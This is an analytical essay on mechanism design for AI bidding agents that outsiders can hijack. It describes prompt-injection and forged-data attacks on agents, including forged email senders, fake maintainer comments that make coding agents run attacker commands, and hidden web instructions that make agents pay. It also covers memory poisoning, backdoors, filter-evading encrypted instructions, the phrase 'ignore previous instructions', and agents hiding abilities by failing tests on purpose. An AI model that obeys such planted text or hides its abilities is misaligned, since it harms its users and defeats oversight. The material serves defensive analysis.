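The generalized Vickrey auction relies on each signal being a single number, but real information usually has several parts. In 2006, Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, Benny Moldovanu and William Zame proved that this can rule out useful ex post mechanisms altogether, even if the designer can use payments. As Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) summarise the result in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, if private information is continuous and has more than one dimension, the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive compatible in generic environments are constant, meaning that they pick the same outcome whatever anyone reports. "Generic" covers almost all ways in which values could depend on the signals, but excludes special cases such as purely private values.

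The difficulty arises, for example, in a committee whose members each have an estimate of a project's quality, which matters to everyone, and a personal liking for it, which matters only to them. A member who thinks the project is good but dislikes it may value it as much as a member who thinks it is poor but loves it. Both have the same incentives, so no payment can get them to report differently, even though the rest of the committee would like to know which estimate the member holds. The decision can therefore depend on a member's information only through the total value that member places on the project. This restricts the decision rule differently for each member, and in general only a constant rule, which makes the same decision whatever the members report, satisfies all the restrictions.

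Without payments, it can be impossible to base a decision on people's reports without tempting someone to lie, even when each person's private information is a single number. Feng and colleagues consider two agents choosing between a safe option worth 0 and a risky project. Each agent values the project at its own signal plus half of the other's, with signals between −1 and 1. Suppose agent 1's signal is −0.2. If agent 2's signal is 0.8, both want the project. If agent 2's signal is 0.2, only agent 2 does. A rule that approved the project only in the first case would tempt agent 2 to report 0.8 in the second, so a rule that keeps agents truthful must treat both cases alike. A chain of such comparisons connects all the cases, so the rule's decision cannot depend on the reports at all.

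In this example, payments solve the problem. If the project goes ahead, the designer charges each agent half of the other's reported signal, so each agent cares only about its own signal. But then a signal planted with one agent changes what the other pays.

The 2006 theorem does not apply to ordinary auctions. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that the proof requires that, for any two outcomes, at least two people care which one occurs. A bidder who cares only about what it receives is indifferent between a rival winning and nobody winning. Bikhchandani constructs an ex post mechanism for this case, provided that a bidder's signal affects its own value at least as much as anyone else's. Under this mechanism, the seller sometimes keeps the item when the two highest values are close. The winner's payment still depends on the other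 bidders' reports, so poisoned signals can still change it.

Relaxing the other conditions has had mixed results. *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions* (Hashimoto, 2008) extends the impossibility to much more general preferences over money. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example that escapes the impossibility by requiring each player's strategy to be optimal only given the information that the mechanism reveals. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) had already shown that with multidimensional signals, even the weaker Bayesian guarantees are compatible with efficient outcomes only in special cases.

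None of these theorems is about outsiders, but together they pose a problem for a designer of public decisions. A constant rule is safe from planted information but useless, because it ignores all information. Most rules that respond to rich information work only under particular beliefs, which an outsider may be able to change.

### Forged facts in working products

An outsider can more easily plant a false fact when the agent wrongly believes it comes from a trustworthy source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) shows how to deceive widely used products in this way.

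When an agent opens an inbox or a web page, software turns the contents into structured text, with punctuation marking where each item and field begins. The service supplies some fields, such as an email's sender, but others, such as the body, contain whatever a stranger typed. An attacker can write punctuation in the body that looks like the start of a new item, so that the model sees a second email from a sender the attacker chose. An ordinary program would treat the fake punctuation as plain text, but a language model judges what it probably means, so the imitation doesn't have to be exact. The attack fooled GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of trials even with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

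Choi and colleagues built three main attacks. The last two use GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code.

| Forged fact | Hiding place | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier of a button | Product review | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Agent clicks "Buy Now" while trying to read more reviews |
| Author of a comment | Discussion of a software fault | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Agent runs the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix |
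| Record of a completed code check | Description of a proposed change | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Agent accepts malicious code without reading it |

In all three cases, the agent was doing what its user asked. Claude in Chrome and the coding agents asked for approval first, but this offered little protection. Claude in Chrome's request didn't identify the button it was about to click, and Claude Code believed the malicious command was the maintainer's suggestion and described it that way.

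These were demonstrations, and the success rates below come from separate tests. Across six 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the forgeries worked in 31.3–43.3% of trials on records such as emails and calendar entries, and in 33.3–100% on web pages. In a simulated workplace, 49.1% of the forgeries worked on an agent running on GPT-5.2, compared with only 0.2% of attacks that used smuggled instructions. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of criminals using the method. Woohyuk Choi told the outlet that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix.

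The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% reflects what developers have been defending against. A filter that scans for commands such as "ignore previous instructions" finds none in a forged author name. One such filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, caught 326 of 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. Another kind of defence checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, and here they do, because the user asked for the maintainer's fix. LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck, which works this way, let 94 of the 108 forgeries through. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one.

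Tracking where each piece of data came from works better. The strictest version of CaMeL, a system that does this, stopped every forgery, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. Another method adds random tags to field names or buttons so that an attacker cannot guess them. OpenAI's Atlas browser labels buttons this way and resisted the "Buy Now" attack. In the simulated workplace, random tags cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7% and left the agent nearly as useful as before.

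The forgeries that succeeded despite the random tags mostly added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole. A bidding agent that estimates an item's value from past sales would be vulnerable to this. If nine genuine sales averaged 6, one forged sale at 26 would raise the average to 8. Tracking the source of a statement also does not reveal whether it is true. A genuine review, correctly labelled as a stranger's opinion, can still exaggerate what the item is worth, and an agent that ignored all such reviews would lose the honest ones too.

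## Outsiders who replace the agent's instructions or goals

An agent that wrongly believes an item is worth 8 is still trying to make money for the firm. An outsider who can give the agent orders doesn't have to mislead it about the item's value. The agent may know that the item is worth 6 and still bid 10 because it followed an instruction in the item description.

### Orders and information in one sequence

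A language model receives the firm's instructions, the item description and the auctioneer's messages as one long sequence of *tokens*, short pieces of text converted into lists of numbers. It uses the whole sequence to work out what to write next. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to give its principal's instructions more weight than text from a web page. But this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's calculations prevents it from following an order in the item description.

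*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model that represents instructions and data in the same space cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between them. The paper compares prompt injection to a problem in ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to smuggle in data that the machine would run as a program. Individual fixes blocked particular attacks, but a full defence required changes at several levels of the system at once.

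An agent also cannot ignore every instruction from a stranger. If the auction page requires bids in whole thousands by noon, a useful agent complies. It has to judge which requests fit the firm's purpose, and an attacker can write one that seems to. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as commands added to a Wikipedia article, but the most effective recent ones resemble the tricks con artists play on people. They give a plausible business reason and claim someone has already authorised the action. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked on ChatGPT in half the tests.

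### Who attacks, and how long it lasts

Prompt injection is one of four ways to redirect an agent.

| Attack | Who acts | When | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Anyone who can write something the agent reads | During a task | Usually until the session ends |
| Jailbreak | Usually the agent's own user | During a conversation | Usually until the conversation ends |
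| Poisoned memory | Anyone who can write something the agent reads and saves | Before the task it affects | Until someone deletes the memory |
| Backdoor | Someone who can alter the model or its training data | Before the firm starts using the model | Until someone removes it or replaces the model |

A jailbreak may not harm the firm that uses the agent. If a firm jailbreaks its own agent so that it will rig bids with a rival, the agent is still serving the firm, its principal, and the victim is the auctioneer.

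In memory poisoning, an agent saves injected text and retrieves it later. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which a travel assistant read a web page containing hidden text, stored a fake booking provider as a trusted fact, and recommended it when someone later asked for travel advice. Forcepoint warns that such entries can resurface months later. A bidding agent might save a planted note in March that the firm always outbids a certain competitor, then overbid in June at an auction whose pages contain nothing suspicious. Forcepoint recommends scoring each memory for risk before storing it, and rejecting or quarantining the riskiest.

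A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Testers who don't know the trigger may see nothing wrong. Of the four attacks, only a backdoor changes the network's parameters, so only it would change the agent's type if type were defined as the parameters rather than the current goal. A backdoor could also affect every bidder whose agent runs on the same model.

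### Attack rates on recent models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) gives detailed results for the public contest that CAISI described. Across 41 scenarios, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security company Gray Swan has run the contest repeatedly, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants try to cause harms such as payments the user never intended.

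Newer models resist prompt injection better, though the amount of improvement varies widely. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results on a Gray Swan benchmark that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
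| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. That is low, but a firm that entered 1,000 auctions should expect about two hijackings if every item description contained an attack of this quality. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than the success rate of a single attempt would suggest. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. The success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks evidently succeed quickly against some targets and almost never against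 others.

Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. For Claude Opus 4.8, an automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with safeguards, VentureBeat found in Anthropic's figures. Human attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures in OpenAI's tests when the attack came directly through chat, and more when it came through tools and outside content. The tests with tools and outside content are the relevant ones for a bidding agent, because it reads outside content all the time.

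The best result so far comes from browser agents running on Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, a remarkable improvement in a few months. But if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets online, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of cases. Attackers also adapt, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says developers can't solve injection once and then stop working on it.

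Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, possibly because a large collection can consist of one attack repeated many times. The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often said they suspected they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

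### Injections on the open web

To find out what attackers do outside contests, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

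The real injections included pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to keep AI agents away, and attempts to make assistants promote one business over others. A few aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages, so the growth rate doesn't show how likely an agent is to encounter an attack. The archive also omits most social media.

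Forcepoint found injections designed to obtain money, including one that contained a complete PayPal transaction with steps for an agent to follow and another that directed agents to a donation link, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects the use of organised tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing such tools by August.

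The security company Zscaler tested a live attack on 26 models. A website posing as software documentation carried hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave its own agent a browser and a payment tool, and sent it to the site. Four models paid, according to SC Media: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and two of Meta's Llama models, the 70B version of Llama 3.3 and the 90B vision version of Llama 3.2. The Llama models date from 2024, so the result is stronger evidence about cheap and older models, which firms do use, than about the best ones. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that any agent outside the test paid.

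Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay under agents' spending limits. An outsider could use the same tactic in an auction, where an instruction to bid 7 instead of 6 would attract much less attention than an instruction to bid 20.

In a second campaign, a fake site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The models erred because they lacked information, not because they obeyed an attacker's instructions.

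### What an order costs the bidder

If the highest rival bid is again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, an honest bid of 6 earns the firm 1.8 on average. An order to bid 10 cuts this to 1.0, just as a false belief that the item is worth 10 would. An order to bid 0 cuts it to 0. A rival who wants the item can therefore do the firm more harm, on average, than a seller who wants a high price.

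If the outsider also controls the highest rival bid, the firm loses almost 4, as it did with the false belief. An order to bid 20 could raise the loss to almost 14. An outsider who gives orders can get that bid without convincing the agent that the value is 20, which deception would require.

The success rate of the attack determines how much this matters. Suppose the outsider enters its high bid only after learning that the agent has obeyed an order to bid 10. If the attack works with probability p, the firm expects about

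1.8(1 − p) − 4p = 1.8 − 5.8p.

With values in thousands of dollars, the expected gain falls from $1,800 to $1,684 if attacks succeed 2% of the time, to $640 at 20%, and to zero at about 31%. The published rates don't come from tests on bidding agents, so these figures only indicate the scale. Still, they show that a firm could reasonably keep using an agent that attackers sometimes hijack, although it could no longer rely on the auction's guarantee that an honest bidder never loses money.

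### A theorem about training

Changing the auction's payments will not help if the agent no longer compares payoffs. The remaining defence is a model that outsiders cannot redirect. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that training cannot produce such a model if it makes bad behaviour rare but not impossible.

They score each sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as honesty, and treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

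P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Training can make α tiny. But a prompt s changes the odds in favour of the bad part to

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Text that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore brings out the bad part. The theorem assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the last ratio by more than β on average. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by roughly e^β. If P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt, then some prompt of length

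(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε.

If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so an attack of four sentences is enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences to the bound. Protective instructions at the start of the prompt lengthen the attack roughly in proportion to their own length. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to the bound. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text, and the attacker has to write more to overcome them.

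Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a small model from 2023. They couldn't extract the model's own bad part, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. About three sentences were enough. They estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model as in the version without alignment training, and they conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

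The mixture assumption is the main point of dispute, since a real model may not divide into two parts that stay a fixed distance apart. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, and it guarantees that a prompt exists without giving an attacker an easy way to find it. It is therefore compatible with the low attack rates on Opus 5. A developer could also avoid the theorem's result by removing a behaviour completely, limiting prompts to less than the required length, or intervening in the model's internal calculations while it runs.

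The first two are not much use to the bidding firm. Its agent must still be able to bid 10, because the next item may be worth 10. The firm wants its agent to stop obeying strangers, but the scores in the theorem depend only on what the model writes, not on who gave the order. A limit of three sentences would rule out most item descriptions.

### Filters around the model

Developers can also screen the model's inputs instead of changing the model, but the results so far are discouraging. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers beat all 12 defences they faced. OpenAI says that input filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

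*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model sees them cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. For example, if prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 and those below 0.5 are safe, a filter that changes nothing below 0.5 and makes no sudden jumps must also leave 0.5 unchanged, so a borderline prompt gets through. If the danger rises steeply enough beyond that point, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. The theorem does not cover filters that alter some safe prompts, or filters that make sudden jumps, such as those that either block or allow each prompt.

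Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that block harmful prompts. They prove that for some models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. In the proof, an attacker hides an instruction in a prompt's choice of words. A program that writes innocent prompts uses a string of random bits to choose between words. The attacker replaces these bits with an encrypted instruction, and the resulting prompt looks like any other. The target model recovers the bits from the words, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

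The model can do this and the filter can't because the key is the solution to a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. Starting with a number r, the solver has to square t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The maker knows the two prime factors of n and can take a shortcut. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times, which raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and gets 16. The maker divides that exponent by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With large enough numbers, only the model has time to finish the squaring.

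This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model and that the model decodes hidden orders. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, and the proof does not show that Claude or GPT works this way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, as when thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016 by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical.

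The next two theorems describe something closer to a backdoor. If the model contains a secret key, and the attacker either shares it or knows a matching public key, no filter with a practical amount of computing power can detect the hidden orders, even one stronger than the model. Whoever trained the model could have built in the key, so a firm that buys its bidding agent from a supplier it doesn't trust cannot rely on screening the agent's inputs.

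Another theorem extends the impossibility to filters that check the model's outputs, but only where harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They also do not rule out defences that use the model's internal workings, or filters as capable as the model itself, though someone would then have to verify that the filter was trustworthy. In the auction, a few lines of ordinary code can reject any bid above 6, however the attacker hid the instruction. The same code would let through a bid of 0, which would cost the firm its entire expected gain of 1.8.

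## When an agent's preferences are rewritten partway through

The damage from replacing an agent's goal depends on when it is replaced. An order to bid 20 has no effect once a firm's agent has submitted a sealed bid of 6. But if the agent still has choices to make after bidding, an outsider can do harm even though the bid was honest. Most mechanism design does not account for this timing because it treats a player's type as fixed.

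### One type from start to finish

The framework Bergemann and colleagues published in September 2026 is for AI agents whose goals and abilities the designer doesn't know. Events in the framework happen in a fixed order. An agent's type has four parts: the actions it can take, its payoff from each action in each state of the world, its belief about which state is likely, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting.

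1. Chance draws the state of the world and the agent's type, and the agent learns its type.
2. The agent reports a type.
3. The mechanism recommends a plan, which assigns an action to each piece of information the agent might receive.
4. The agent receives its information.
5. The agent acts. It gets its own payoff plus a reward that depends on its report, its action and the state.

A reward of minus infinity stands for a forbidden action. The report can be a statement, a score on a safety test, a record from a trial period or an action that the agent submits for approval. An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks.

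As in Myerson's model with hidden actions, the agent must be both honest and obedient. The mechanism must also deter a *double deviation*, in which the agent lies and then disobeys. Suppose a firm wants its agent to leave a large budget unspent, but the agent can spend it and would gain 5 by doing so. If the agent reveals this ability, the firm rewards it with 6 for holding the money and nothing for spending it. If the agent appears unable to spend large sums, the firm offers 3 for holding and, expecting no serious harm, 2 for anything else.

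| | Holds the money | Spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals its ability | 6 | 5 |
| Hides its ability | 3 | 7 |

An agent that only lies gets 3 and one that only disobeys gets 5, both less than 6, but an agent that does both gets 7. The firm can fix this by cutting the reward of 2 to zero. An agent that really can't spend large sums still prefers to hold, and it can't claim the 6 because it would fail the test.

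The agent's type is drawn at random only once, in step 1. Bergemann and colleagues recognise that an AI's preferences depend on its instructions, and they interpret their results as holding for a given prompt. They also call the framework "ultimately static". It can treat a long series of actions as a single choice, but the agent's preferences over those series stay fixed. A prompt injection in the middle of a task changes the prompt, which the results take as given.

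### Before the report, after it, or too late

If an outsider rewrites the agent's preferences between steps 1 and 2, the agent reports its new preferences, and the mechanism treats them like anyone else's. In the second-price auction, an agent that now wants the item as if it were worth 20 bids 20, which is the right bid for that goal. A firm that really values the item at 20 would make the same bid, so no rule that depends only on bids can treat the two differently.

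The auctioneer may still have reason to suspect a bid. If outsiders have hijacked 2% of agents and ordered them all to bid 20, and only one sound agent in 1,000 would bid that much, about 95% of the bids of 20 come from hijacked agents. But if the order is to bid 8, and 10% of sound agents bid 8 anyway, the share falls to 17%. Rejecting suspicious bids would also give a firm with an unusually high value a reason to understate it.

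A different problem arises when an outsider changes an agent's preferences after it reports but before it acts. The agent with the large budget has honestly revealed its ability, and the firm has offered it 6 for holding the money because spending is worth 5 to it. If an outsider then makes spending worth 9, the agent spends the money, even though the reward was right for the preferences it reported. The mechanism works here only if obedience is optimal under the changed preferences, which nobody reported.

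Asking for a second report just before the action doesn't solve this. The agent would truthfully report that spending is now worth 9, and the firm would have to offer more than 9 for holding, so the outsider's change would increase the agent's reward.

After an irrevocable commitment, the change comes too late. This is a real advantage of sealed bids, but early commitment also means acting on less information. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, describe a seller with one item and two bidders. Bidder 1's value is fixed, while bidder 2 will learn tomorrow whether the item is worth 1 or 0 to it. Say that bidder 1's value is 0.5, that bidder 2 has an even chance of either value, and that a gain tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same gain today. Selling today creates an expected value of 0.5. Waiting, and then selling to whoever values the item more, creates

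0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.675.

Suppose an outsider may hijack bidder 2's agent overnight and make it claim a value of 1, whatever bidder 2's true value is. If that happens, bidder 2 always gets the item, and the expected value created is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Waiting is still better on average unless the probability of a hijacking exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. Committing early to prevent an attack makes sense only when the attack is likely or when little useful information is still to come.

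### How large a change an incentive can absorb

A designer who can't prevent late changes can leave room for them. Let U(a) be the agent's total payoff from action a, including any reward, when it reports. Let U′(a) be the total after an outsider has interfered, and suppose that the interference moves the total for each action by at most B. (In earlier examples B was a rival's bid.) If the recommended action a\* originally beats every other action a by more than 2B, then

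U′(a\*) ≥ U(a\*) − B > U(a) + B ≥ U′(a),

and the agent still obeys. The factor of 2 is there because an outsider can make the right action less attractive and a wrong one more attractive at the same time.

In the budget example, holding the money is worth 6 to the agent and spending it is worth 5, so the agent still holds if each value shifts by less than 0.5. If the value of holding falls by 0.6 and the value of spending rises by 0.6, they become 5.4 and 5.6, and the agent spends. Raising the reward for holding from 6 to 15 widens the margin from 1 to 10, so the agent holds under any shift below 5. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for an AI need not cost money and may have no upper limit, so a designer might hope to make the margin as large as they like.

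This hope depends on the agent continuing to value the reward. If an outsider makes the agent indifferent to it, the value of holding the money falls by 15. The condition would then require a margin of more than 30, but the actual margin is 10. With a reward of 1,000, the margin is 995, but the shift is 1,000, so the required margin is more than 2,000. The possible shift grows as fast as the reward, so raising the reward never makes the margin large enough.

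Partial indifference is easier to manage because a large enough reward still works. If an agent values rewards at a tenth of what it did before and gains 5 from spending the money, it will hold the money for any reward above 50. But if the outsider has made the agent want to lose rewards, raising the rewards makes it more eager to disobey. An agent that has accepted an order to win no matter what is probably closer to being fully indifferent to rewards than to having slightly different preferences.

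Some good mechanisms have no margin. In the second-price auction, bidding 6.01 instead of 6 almost never changes the result, so even a slight preference for higher numbers can change the agent's bid. The harm is small, however, because an agent whose payoffs have changed by at most B will never choose an action that was originally more than 2B worse than the best one. If B is $5 and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10,000, the agent may overbid by almost $450, but this costs the firm at most $10 on average.

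Bergemann and colleagues also construct a reward scheme that cancels an agent's stake in the outcome. It rewards each agent for how well its report fits the other agents' reports, then subtracts the payoff the agent reported for the chosen action. An honest agent is then indifferent between the permitted actions, and a reward of minus infinity bans the rest. A late change of preferences has no effect if the scheme permits only one action after each report and the ban holds, but if it permits several, even a tiny change determines which one the agent chooses.

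Another of their mechanisms explicitly assumes a limit on how far preferences can stray. A human wants an action that matches a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A strong AI knows θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. A weak AI monitor knows b and chooses the strong AI's reward schedule from a menu, but the monitor has a bias of its own. Each schedule exactly cancels one value of b. It also allows two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and the strong AI will sometimes take one of them if the monitor chose the wrong schedule. The monitor dislikes these extremes enough to choose the right schedule, provided its own bias is no more than about 0.17 in either direction. The human then gets exactly θ without knowing either bias.

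This guarantee covers only the monitor's bias. Suppose an outsider raises the strong AI's bias by 0.1 after the monitor has chosen. The strong AI now aims for θ + 0.1, and when that exceeds 1, which happens a tenth of the time, it jumps to 1.8. The human's average squared error is about 0.081. The same attack would cause an error of 0.01 under a plain schedule without the extreme actions, so the temptation that keeps the monitor honest also makes the error from a late attack about eight times as large.

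### Preferences that change by a known law

Economists study preferences that change over time in *dynamic mechanism design*. In the standard model that Bergemann and Välimäki set out, a transition function gives the probabilities of a player's type next period, based on its current type and the current decision. Types evolve independently across players. Everyone knows the transition functions from the start, and the designer commits to rules for the whole relationship.

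Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction to this setting. In each period, a player pays for the cost that its presence imposes on the others, so that overall it gains exactly what it adds to the total. In the example with two bidders, bidder 2 pays 0.05 today for making bidder 1 wait, and 0.5 tomorrow if it takes the item. Its expected gain is

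0.9 × ½ × (1 − 0.5) − 0.05 = 0.175,

which is the difference between the 0.675 that the sale creates with bidder 2 and the 0.5 it would create without it. Honest reporting and continued participation are optimal after every history, so a player whose value has changed has good reason to report the new one.

Whether an agent does best by reporting honestly today can depend on the transition function, including any later hijacking. Suppose bidder 2's agent knows that someone will hijack it overnight and make it claim a value of 1. It would then win for certain tomorrow and pay 0.5 for an item worth 0.5 on average, after paying 0.05 for the delay. It does better today by falsely reporting that its chance of a high value is below 1/9, because the seller then gives the item to bidder 1 immediately. The lie happens to help everyone, since selling now creates a value of 0.5 instead of 0.45.

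*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) shows how to reach efficient decisions while balancing the players' payments, so that nobody has to put in outside money. The mechanism is incentive compatible only in the Bayesian sense, so mere suspicion of tampering could undermine it, as it did Myerson's trading plan.

When the designer wants revenue instead of efficiency, the question is how much a player can earn from its private information. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, answer it with a formula for the effect of a player's current type on its expected payoff. For a single agent, Novikov writes it as

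dV/dθ₀ = E[Σ δᵗ Iₜ ∂uₜ/∂θₜ].

V is the agent's expected payoff, θ₀ is its initial type, uₜ is its payoff in period t, and δ is the weight on each period relative to the one before. Iₜ, the *impulse response*, measures how much a small change in the initial type moves the type in period t. If a difference in type shrinks by a tenth each period, Iₜ is 0.9ᵗ, or 0.35 after ten periods and 0.005 after fifty. A seller who wants revenue distorts sales to reduce what the agent earns from its initial information, and these distortions fade as Iₜ falls.

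The theory could account for hijackings that followed a known probability distribution. If an agent had a 1% chance each period of receiving an unrelated new type, Iₜ would be multiplied by a further 0.99ᵗ. Sales would become efficient a little sooner, but "efficient" would mean serving whatever type the agent had at the time, including one that an outsider had planted. A real outsider also doesn't follow a known distribution, because it can wait until the agent is about to make its most valuable purchase and choose the new preferences for that purchase.

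### Corruption without a law

Cryptographers assume a limit on how many players an attacker can control, but they assume nothing about how often players are corrupted or what corrupted players do. They classify attackers by when the attackers choose their targets.

| Type of corruption | When the attacker chooses | What happens to a corrupted player |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Before the protocol starts | Stays corrupted |
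| Adaptive | At any time, using what it has seen so far | Stays corrupted |
| Mobile | At any time | May recover when the attacker moves on |

The timing of an attack matters for a jury like those that Kleros draws at random. Suppose there are 100 AI jurors, the jury has three members and an attacker can hijack ten jurors. If the attacker has to choose its ten before the draw, it has a 2.6% chance of controlling at least two of the three jury members. If it can wait until the names are public, it can hijack two of them and always control the majority. The random draw protects against adaptive corruption only if the jurors' identities stay secret until they have voted.

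Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung introduced mobile corruption in 1991, with computer viruses in mind. An attacker who never controls more than ten of 100 jurors at once could still control each of them at some point within ten rounds. This defeats some protections that look adequate in any single round. For example, a firm might split a password between 100 agents so that any 11 of them can reconstruct it. A mobile attacker who collects ten pieces in the first round and ten more in the second has enough to do so. The standard defense is to replace all the pieces between rounds with new ones that can't be combined with the old.

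These cryptographic models fit hijacked AI agents better than a transition function does. Most prompt injections wear off, so corruption is often mobile, while a backdoor is closer to static corruption. But the designer needs a credible limit on how many agents an attacker can control at once, and if all 100 jurors run on the same model, one successful attack may work on all of them.

### Fifty rounds and fifty openings

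A mechanism with many rounds gives an outsider many chances to interfere. If the risk of a hijacking is 1% in each of 50 rounds, and the rounds are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

The harm depends on how long each hijacking lasts. If the agent stays hijacked until someone restarts it from a clean state, the expected number of bad rounds is as follows.

| Restart | Expected bad rounds out of 50 |
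|---|---|
| Never | 10.9 |
| Every 10 rounds | 2.7 |
| Every round | 0.5 |

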